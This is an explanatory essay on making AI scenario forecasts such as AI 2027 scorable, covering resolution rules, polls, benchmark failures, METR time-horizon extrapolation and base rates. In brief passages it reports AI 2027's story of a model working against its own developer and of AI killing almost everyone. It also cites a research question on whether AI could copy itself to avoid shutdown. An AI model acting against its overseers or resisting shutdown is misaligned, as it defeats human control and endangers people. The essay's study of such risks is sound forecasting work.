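# Calibrating scenario forecasts of AI progress, deployment and public concern

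## What a scenario forecast claims and what calibration means for it

A scenario forecast is a story about future events, with dates, that its writers think likely enough to compare with what happens. Several groups have written such stories about artificial intelligence (AI), including the widely read *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). The stories tend to combine AI progress (what the systems can do), deployment (how much people and firms use and pay for them) and public concern (how worried people are about them).

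A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Weather forecasters can check their calibration within months, because they publish a chance of rain every day. A scenario forecast is harder to check because it tells one story about a future that will happen only once, and most of its statements have no probabilities attached.

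### Scenarios that explore and scenarios that predict

Many AI scenarios are published with no claim that they will come true. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios range from a plateau, where AI hits technical limits, to a takeoff, where AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. The Centre wants policymakers to use them to stress-test policies, reasoning that a policy that works across very different futures is safer than one that works in a single future.

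To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which allow 512 combinations. The team removed those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) circulate without large-scale misuse, explaining that misuse matters more to policymakers, even though the harmless case is not unlikely. Because of choices like this, readers can't work out the odds of a bad outcome afterwards by counting how many of the stories end badly. The set's takeaways do still include a judgment of likelihood, that non-disruptive scenarios are "unlikely".

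Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) belongs to the other kind. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, followed by a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. He subtitled the essay "Daniel's median future" and said he knew of no equally detailed trajectory that was clearly more plausible. He also said he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

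Events diverged from Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* less than he expected. He reviewed his predictions in an Asterisk interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He correctly predicted the progression from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, then to agents that can use a computer. He also predicted training runs costing over $100 million and a fight over chip exports to China, although he put the fight in 2024 and the American restrictions came in 2022. He expected companies to develop agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. New chip factories took longer than he predicted. His largest miss was about society. The essay describes a 2026 internet split into territories, each with its own AI-driven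 propaganda and censorship, and he now thinks he was probably just wrong about that. He also believes he underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

This record is good but hard to quantify. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for these claims, so we can't check whether the things he thought 70% likely happened 70% of the time. He concedes that his statements about chip factories were too vague to judge properly. Whether the export controls count as a hit depends on how large an error in the date the grader allows, and the graders were Kokotajlo himself and an interviewer who called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". The record is also subject to a selection effect, because a 2021 story that went badly wrong is less likely to lead to an interview five years later. Kokotajlo judged his story by comparison, saying that critics should produce one they wrote in 2021 that is as detailed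 as his and more accurate.

He defends the story form as a complement to ordinary forecasting, where people assign probabilities to specific events. Writing out every step can show that a possibility has flaws, or that it is more coherent than it first seemed. It can also raise new questions. He says he thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings only because his story had reached that point.

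### The story in AI 2027

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, published with four co-authors in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is in the lead. OpenBrain uses its AI agents for AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI assistants. It earns $35 billion in 2026, which is a claim about deployment. In February 2027 China steals its best model. The main claim about AI progress is that in March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at such a company does, much faster and more cheaply. AI then takes over the rest of the research, and by December 2027 it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Before then, a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest model is working against the company. The scenario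 also makes a claim about public concern, that 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to go on. In the "race" ending they do, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they switch to a safer design and humans remain in control.

The team wrote that "our goal is predictive accuracy," so they did not present this as a thought experiment. But they meant a weaker claim than many readers understood, and the difference lies in the distinction between mode and median.

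### The most likely year and the middle of the range

A probability is a number between 0 and 100% that expresses how strongly a forecaster expects an event. A forecaster who is unsure when an event will happen can spread the 100% over several years. The invented figures below show how a forecaster might do this for the arrival of the first superhuman coder.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
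|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 82% |
| Later or never | 18% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%, here 2029. Both describe the same beliefs, so this forecaster could honestly write a story set in 2027 and still offer odds of four to one against the event happening that year. The median is later than the mode because the event can come only a little earlier than expected but may come decades later.

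The AI 2027 team was in roughly this position. When the writing began in 2024, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, co-author Eli Lifland recalls in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still his mode, according to co-author Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*. The others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland's were 2030 for the superhuman coder and about 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is broadly better than people. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly one chance in five that things move at least that quickly. The date stayed at 2027 partly for convenience. Alexander admitted that changing it would have been annoying, and Lifland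 says that moving the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work.

AI 2027 gives less certain predictions as its story goes on. Those through the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and the scenario describes them as substantially more grounded than the rest. For the climb during 2027 from an AI that does most of a research engineer's job to one that beats people at everything, it gives "roughly our median guess" and describes a pace up to about five times slower or faster as plausible. A year's progress could then take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. By the scenario's own assessment, the revenue figure for 2026 deserves more trust than the poll figure for October 2027.

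A scenario differs from a list of best guesses in two other ways. Lifland told AXRP that if some drastic event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one. But the chance of at least one such event within two years is about 52%. The team therefore included some unlikely events, though Lifland suspects too few. They also had to choose details that nobody could know. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems have in the story.

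The median time for a whole path is generally not the sum of the medians for its steps. Suppose a path has two independent steps, and each takes one year with probability 60% and ten years with probability 40%. The median for each step is one year, but the chance that both are quick is only 36%, so the median for the whole path is eleven years, not two. A scenario that gives every step its median duration can therefore reach its ending well before the writer's median date for it. The effect is smaller if a quick first step makes a quick second step more likely, which Lifland believes is the case here. It still appears in his later dates. His median dates for full coding automation and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything are three years apart, while his median for the time between the two is 1.25 years.

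### How a mode became a prophecy

Lifland thinks the scenario's name helped focus attention on the year more than the team had anticipated. Some readers took 2027 as the exact prediction, and some were annoyed to find it was not the authors' median.

The confusion reached the newspapers when the team published a new model with later dates. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", one of several articles in which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found "substantial errors". Its reply of January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, explains that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with new median-based results. The arithmetic matters. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2028 to about 2030, a delay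 of two years, and a reader who starts the count at 2027 makes it three. (The team's dates have since moved slightly earlier again, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records.)

The team was at fault as well as the journalists. It concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It did not add a note to the top of the scenario, explaining that 2027 was the modal year and that its medians were somewhat later, until November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

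### What calibration can test

A grader who knows what the team believed still needs many outcomes to judge whether those beliefs were good. Suppose the forecaster in the table gives 20% to fifty separate claims. If about ten come true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If twenty-five come true, 20% was far too low, and if only two do, it was too high.

A sensible starting point for each of those probabilities is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If ten of fifty similar claims came true, the base rate is 20%. A forecaster who gives every new claim a 20% probability may be perfectly calibrated but still of little use, because the forecasts don't indicate which claims will come true.

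People also disagree about the reference class, meaning which past cases are comparable, and they can't settle that by counting cases. In the interview with Asterisk, Clara Collier pointed out that at almost any moment in history it was correct to predict that no Industrial Revolution was about to happen. Kokotajlo answered that there is always more than one trend to extrapolate, and that economic growth looks very different over a few decades than over many centuries, during which the growth rate has risen.

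A whole scenario can be graded only once, and one result is almost no evidence about calibration. If someone gave AI 2027 a 20% chance of being right about its main date, either outcome would be consistent with that number. The full text will certainly be wrong somewhere, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that a detailed story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims.

One way around this is to break the story into many claims and grade each one, but chance still has a large effect on the result. Of twenty independent claims at 70%, fourteen should come true on average, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would land outside the range of twelve to sixteen about one time in five. Claims from one story also depend on each other. If the superhuman coder arrives two years late, the leak, the backlash and the poll result will probably come late too, so the four misses provide little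 more evidence than one. Most claims in AI 2027 also lack a stated probability, so somebody has to assign one before the predicted date.

The other way is to judge forecasters by their record over many forecasts. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform, and Kokotajlo's record includes his 2021 essay. Such records are some evidence, but it is unclear how far skill on one kind of question carries over to another. When asked how much his earlier success should count in favour of AI 2027, Kokotajlo replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He said the newer scenario covers fewer years but includes more technological transitions.

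A forecaster can use both routes. The first step is to rewrite the story as questions, each with a date, a source and a threshold, so that "20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem" becomes a question about a particular poll in a particular month. The forecaster then gathers measured trends, company revenues, past polls and base rates as evidence for each strand of the story. Next, the forecaster puts a probability on each question, works out which outcomes are likely to occur together, and pools the result with other people's estimates. Once the dates have passed, graders score each probability against the outcome using a formula called a scoring rule. They can also compare the pace of real events with the pace of the story. The forecaster then uses the errors to correct the next forecast.

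## Turning a story into questions that can be scored

A grader can only mark a claim right or wrong if people would agree afterwards on whether it came true. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes the clairvoyance test, a way to check this in advance. A question is too vague if someone who could see the whole future would have to ask for clarification before answering it. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, while a question about marrying Jane Smith by this time next year passes.

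Most sentences in a scenario can't be scored as written. The poll claim in AI 2027 is missing only the name of a poll, but the claim that an AI model is working against its own company would take much longer to define precisely enough to score.

### Writing the rule

The first step is to copy out each statement in the story that could turn out to be false. Many sentences contain several. For example, the claim that China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027 includes a theft, a thief, the quality of the model and a date, and a grader needs to know which of these have to be right. The question writer also needs to specify which real companies count as OpenBrain.

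Each claim then needs a resolution rule, a written statement of the measured quantity, threshold, date and source that will settle the question. The wordings below are invented examples for four claims from AI 2027.

| Claim in the story | Possible question | What the question misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 | Will any American company that mainly sells AI models report revenue of at least $35 billion for calendar year 2026? | Whether the money comes from AI agents |
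| China steals the best American model in February 2027 | Will the US government publicly accuse China, by the end of 2027, of stealing an American company's trained model? | Thefts that stay secret |
| A superhuman coder exists in March 2027 | Will at least three of five named experts say by 31 March 2027 that such a system exists? | Systems that a company has shown to nobody |
| 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem in October 2027 | What share will Gallup report for AI in its October 2027 poll? | People who fear AI but name another problem |

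Forecasters answer the poll question with a number because a yes-or-no question with a 20% threshold would treat results of 1% and 19% as the same miss. There is no published number for the superhuman coder, so the rule relies on judges.

Some rules score a reaction to an event instead of the event itself. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a workshop on AI risk with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The organisers defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that leads a head of state or senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Anyone can check whether an official has done so, but a small disaster could count if just one official expressed concern about it.

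A good rule also covers problems with the source. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize…* (2025) specifies which column of the leaderboard to read, the day the question closes and what happens if the organisers disqualify a model. For questions that run longer, the author should name a second source in case the main one stops publishing, and a person or panel to decide the outcome if the publisher changes its definitions.

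The last check is to give two strangers the rule and a few invented outcomes, and see whether they settle the question the same way. The predictions in the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, show why this helps. One was that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard". The report's team marked it a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a web development leaderboard, though they noted that this was not an overall lead. A stranger could easily have marked it a miss. Another prediction was that opposition to data centres would take the US "by storm" and sway certain elections in 2026. It received a "partial" before the November elections.

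People can misread even a clearly defined quantity. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the coming year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists the questions, including one about the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company steadily triples its monthly revenue over a year, its annualized revenue in December is more than 50% higher than its actual revenue for that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later read the 33 explanations that forecasters had left. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full-year total, and the other 22 were too vague to classify.

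Judges can settle claims that have no data source, but forecasters are then predicting what the judges will decide. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel which of several scenarios AI would most resemble in 2030, and had panelists predict how the panel would vote. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario. The Institute first reported this as the probability of that scenario and corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two are very different, because if everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority for it would be zero.

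### A worked example: "the public grows alarmed about AI"

Suppose a scenario says that the public grows alarmed about AI during 2025. The forecaster first has to decide whose alarm counts and how to measure it. AI Digest chose American adults and a question the polling company Gallup asks them every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. The nearest existing category was "advancement of computers/technology".

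AI Digest then asked forecasters what percentage of Americans would name that category by 31 December 2025. This headline could refer to the December poll, the highest poll of the year or the average for the whole year. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement…*, a copy of the question on a prediction market site, gives the full rule, which defines the answer as the average of the four most recent months of Gallup results as of 31 December 2025.

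The average depends on which months it covers. By Epoch AI's figures, it was 0.38% for September to December 2024 but 0.45% for March to December. Averaging reduces sampling error, which is large relative to percentages this small, but it hides sudden changes. If the monthly results were 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% and then 8% after a frightening incident in December, the question would resolve at about 2.4%.

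The rule also covers the possibility that Gallup adds a category called "AI" or something similar. AI Digest would add that category to "computers and technology" if it found that no respondents were in both, and otherwise take the larger of the two. Adding them could otherwise count some people twice, because Gallup lets people name more than one problem. Suppose 3% of respondents fell under AI and 1% under computers and technology. The correct total would be 4% if nobody named both, and 3% if everyone in the smaller group also named AI. Taking the larger category therefore gives the lowest total consistent with the poll.

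The clause doesn't cover the case where Gallup stops asking the question in June. The "most recent four months" would still exist, so the rule would still produce a result, using spring data. A cautious author would add that the last poll must date from the final quarter, and would name a replacement poll.

Two people applying these rules independently would almost certainly agree on the result. Epoch AI reports that the question settled at 0.625%, while the median forecast was 2%.

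The number is now precise, but it measures something narrower than alarm. It may leave out someone who is terrified of AI but even more worried about rent, and include someone who complains about smartphones. It also depends on how prominent the issue is relative to other news, so a war or a recession could lower it while fear of AI rises. A low result is therefore weak evidence that the public is calm.

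Adding a second question recovers some of what is lost. For its 2026 survey, AI Digest included a YouGov poll on whether people expect AI to do more good or harm. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks…* uses the share who think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks minus the share who think the opposite. It accepts either of two wordings, so a small change to YouGov's wording would not void the question. This measures opinion directly but doesn't show whether people care enough for it to affect their vote, and a scenario in which frightened voters force politicians to act requires both negative opinion and that level of concern.

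### How questions break

The 2025 survey also relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company sorts dangerous capabilities into categories and gives each a risk level. One question was whether OpenAI would report a "High" level for persuasion by the end of the year. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so AI Digest had nothing to check and voided the question. As a result, the median forecast of 40% can't be scored.

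In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that a related question, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would also resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked the risk differently. Epoch AI instead listed it as a "Yes" in its final results, and wrote in its analysis that the later model GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. That may be the fairer outcome, but the median forecast was 30%, so most forecasters got wrong a question that would not have hurt their scores had it stayed ambiguous. The rule could have quoted OpenAI's old definition in full and named a panel to apply it if the company dropped the category.

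A different problem arises when a measure is discredited, because the question can still be scored. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) of 500 software tasks, and AI Digest told forecasters that human annotators had checked them. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, below the median forecast of 88%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the gap, since the estimates it knew of put the error rate between 5 and 10%. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

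The forecast question can still be scored using the 80.9% result, but it is now unclear what that result means. The forecasters may have overestimated the models, or been roughly right about the models and wrong about the benchmark. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so nobody can simply correct the number. A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI coding is improving should base the claim on several measures.

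Benchmarks can also change while a question is open. OSWorld tests whether AI can operate a computer, and its maintainers replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025. About a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, which can also change. AI Digest avoided this problem for Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity problems, by tying its question to the version published in August 2024. But specifying a version only helps if someone runs all of it. The question on RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research, specified all seven original tasks, but the result used to settle it covered only five.

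A question's background information can mislead people even when the rule is sound. For the revenue question, AI Digest printed a starting value of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, but that total included OpenAI's figure from August. Epoch AI later put the true total at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters had reasoned that revenue would double or triple, and tripling gives $14.1 billion from the printed figure but $19.2 billion from the corrected one. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the old baseline explains only part of the error. Anyone grading the forecasts still has to separate a bad growth estimate from a bad starting point. The simplest protection is to print each baseline figure with its date.

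### Choosing questions that bear on the scenario

Questions can easily pass all these tests and provide almost no evidence about whether the scenario is coming true. To address this, Scoblic and Tetlock propose writing a cluster of short-term questions for each imagined future. They take four futures for China in 2050 from a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. For "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China will control a disputed island by a certain date, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster will overtake Voice of America among African audiences.

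One of these outcomes alone should not change anyone's mind about 2050, but if the forecasts for all of them rise together, the future they point to has become more likely. Policymakers can see this before any of the events happen. Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions to be as varied as possible, so that a single misleading sign can't dominate. They also favour questions that could count against the scenario, because people who have pictured a future in detail tend to notice only the evidence for it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University applied the idea on its forecasting platform, Foretell.

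In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman add steps between the story and the questions. A team breaks the scenario into drivers, the forces that produce it, and looks for signals that each driver is getting stronger or weaker. It turns the signals into questions and keeps the most informative ones. In AI 2027, one driver is the use of AI to do AI research, and a signal might be the share of experiments that a company's AI agents run without help.

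Metaculus has a series of questions built on AI 2027, written with input from the scenario's authors. It covers AI capabilities, the race between the US and China, and government oversight, and readers can propose questions on missing parts of the story. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI…* (2025) is close to the scenario's poll claim. It is about the share who will name AI or computer technology as the most important problem in January 2028, three months after the date in the story. The forecasters' combined estimate has been as high as 19.3%, and was 11.7% at another time. On a single date, a backlash that comes a year late would look the same as one that never comes, so it would help to repeat the question for later years.

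None of this provides a way to compare two candidate questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure the difference between them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) starts with an "ultimate question", here whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each interviewee named plausible earlier events that would change their estimate, then events that would change it further, which produced a branching diagram called a conditional tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules. For each question, up to eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

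A question is informative if the answer is likely to change the forecaster's mind by a lot. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen scores low. McCaslin and colleagues express the result as the share of the uncertainty about the ultimate question that the answer is expected to remove. A standard formula that fits this description uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%:

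H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If U is the ultimate event and C the earlier one, the share of uncertainty removed is

[H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U given C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))] ÷ H(P(U))

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a related project by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives numbers for a worked example. A worried participant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower this estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The entropy is 0.811 at the start, 0.335 if the event happens and 0.878 if it doesn't. The expected entropy afterwards is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, which is 0.769. Asking whether the event happens therefore reduces entropy by 0.042 on average, about 5% of the original 0.811. The Institute describes a question like this as at least 5–10% as informative as being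 told the final answer.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.34%, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, came third with 1.68%.

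These results come from very few people, who spent at most a minute on each forecast and often dealt with tiny probabilities. The scores also depend on what people say they would believe later. The researchers hope to check whether the forecasters really do change their minds once questions start to resolve in 2030. The method is also labor-intensive, since the 75 questions took more than 20 interviews to produce.

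Even the best questions may do little to reduce disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 22 participants who disagreed about the danger of AI spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together by 2030. One of the strongest was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, the subjects of most public arguments about AI, did not seem to be strong ones.

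For AI 2027, a forecaster would choose a nearer ultimate question, such as whether a superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027. Benchmark scores and reports of automated research would probably be much more useful for forecasting that than for forecasting extinction in 2100. Gallup's poll might be almost useless, since public concern could stay low after a superhuman coder appears or rise sharply without one. Public concern is a separate part of the scenario, so it needs its own ultimate question and its own cluster.

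## Evidence for the pace of AI progress

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 needs a reason for choosing 20% over 2% or 60%. Forecasters commonly support such a number by extending a measured trend, counting how often comparable things happened in the past, or building a causal model of how AI research speeds up as AI improves. The AI 2027 team used a causal model that starts from a trend, and critics found mistakes in it.

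### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend in AI progress that people extrapolate most often comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. When a model completes a task, it is usually several times faster than the person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it works for two hours.

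The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each model, the team fitted this curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

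Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of success on a task where t equals h.

If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h divided by t. Kwa and colleagues found a result close to this for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, and the formula gives odds of four to one, or 80%, for a task a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. The same curve gives the model about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. Across models, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on the models' work.

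Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because if the tasks of a certain length happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long but the slope hardly changes.

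### Extending the line to a date

Once a forecaster has a doubling time, the extrapolation is one line of arithmetic:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the suite to 228 tasks, provides inputs for an example forecast. It estimates a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, 402 days before 31 December 2026. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the year in which the fitted data begin.

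| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.05 | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.07 | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.54 | 124 hours |

The shortest of these is about three days of human work and the longest is about three weeks. The rows differ only in the fitting window, which changes the answer more than fivefold.

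The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the middle row's 45 hours could be anywhere from 24 to 102. Varying the trend as well widens the range to between 12 hours (low start, slow trend) and about 280 hours (high start, fast trend).

There are decent arguments for each window. The long one has the most data and carries the least risk of mistaking a lucky year for a change of pace. When Kwa and colleagues restricted their early data to 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months, but they thought that estimate too fragile to extrapolate. The short window leaves out older models, which may be a poor guide because companies now train models with much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers). *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the revised estimates, accepts the faster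 pace as real but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. Companies can multiply that spending quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can only grow about as fast as the budget.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in the test tasks. Switching to the new suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, although METR was mostly retesting the same models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take.

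New data should eventually show which window was right, but the first comparison didn't help much. The three doubling times predict a horizon of roughly seven to nine hours for early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimate is above all three predictions, but the interval contains them.

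Until the data improve, a forecaster can spread probability over the windows instead of choosing one. Suppose the question is whether the best horizon will exceed 40 hours at the end of 2026. A hypothetical forecaster gives the slow, middle and fast trends weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, and estimates the chance of passing 40 hours under them at 20%, 55% and 90% respectively. The combined probability is 55%, compared with 90% from the fast trend alone.

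### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI is a useful second series because it doesn't depend on one set of timed tasks. No single benchmark can rank every model since GPT-4, because the old benchmarks are too easy for recent models and the new ones are too hard for earlier models. Epoch AI links many benchmarks through the models tested on several of them. It assumes that a model's expected score is σ(a × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula has the same shape, but METR bases difficulty on how long humans take to do the tasks, while Epoch AI estimates it from the AI scores.

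The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that scores grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and estimates growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index supports METR's finding that progress sped up in 2024, but it is not independent evidence, because both series cover many of the same models and mostly measure work that a program can check. It gives less support to the claim that the best public models have kept improving at an accelerating rate since then, as the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

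The index is hard to use for dating a milestone because nobody knows what score a superhuman coder would get. At 14 points a year, the best score would be about 185 at the end of 2027. Hours of human work at least suggest a threshold, even if people disagree about where to put it.

### Starting from how rarely such things happen

A forecaster can also ignore the trends at first and ask how often researchers achieve goals as ambitious as AGI. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021). He asked how likely AGI should seem to someone who knows when researchers began trying to build it and that they have not yet succeeded, but has no evidence of how close they are.

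Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. If each year from 1956, when AI became a field, counts as an attempt, there were 70 failures by the end of 2025, and the chance of AGI in 2026 is 1/72, or 1.4%. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of AGI in 1956, which is too high.

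Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability f, chosen from the record of other ambitious research goals. The chance for the next year becomes

1 ÷ (1/f + n)

and the chance of success within the next k years is

k ÷ (1/f + n + k − 1)

His central value for f, when the trials are years, was 1/300. This gives 0.27% for 2026 and 1.3% for the five years to the end of 2030. With f at 1/100 the five-year figure is 2.9%, and with f at 1/1,000 it is 0.5%. These estimates depend heavily on f because 70 failures are little evidence about an event that might have a 0.3% chance each year.

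Counting each year as one attempt to build AGI also gives 1960 and 2025 equal weight, although AI research had far more people and computing power in 2025. Davidson therefore tried counting growth in research effort and in computing power, which raised the probabilities. Considering all the versions, he estimated about an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

Forecasters should treat numbers like these as a starting point and adjust them for other evidence. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2026 or 2027 is about 0.5%. To raise that to 30%, a forecaster needs evidence that is roughly 80 times more likely to appear if AGI is about to arrive than if it isn't. The benchmark trends might be that strong, but anyone who starts from the calendar-year version should be able to explain why they are.

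Past technologies offer a different reference class for estimating the chance that AI progress jumps ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the histories of 37 technologies for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace reported ten clear jumps of more than a century's progress, including the increase in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. On average, a trend had such a jump about once per thousand years. This rate is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers chose many of the trends because they suspected a jump.

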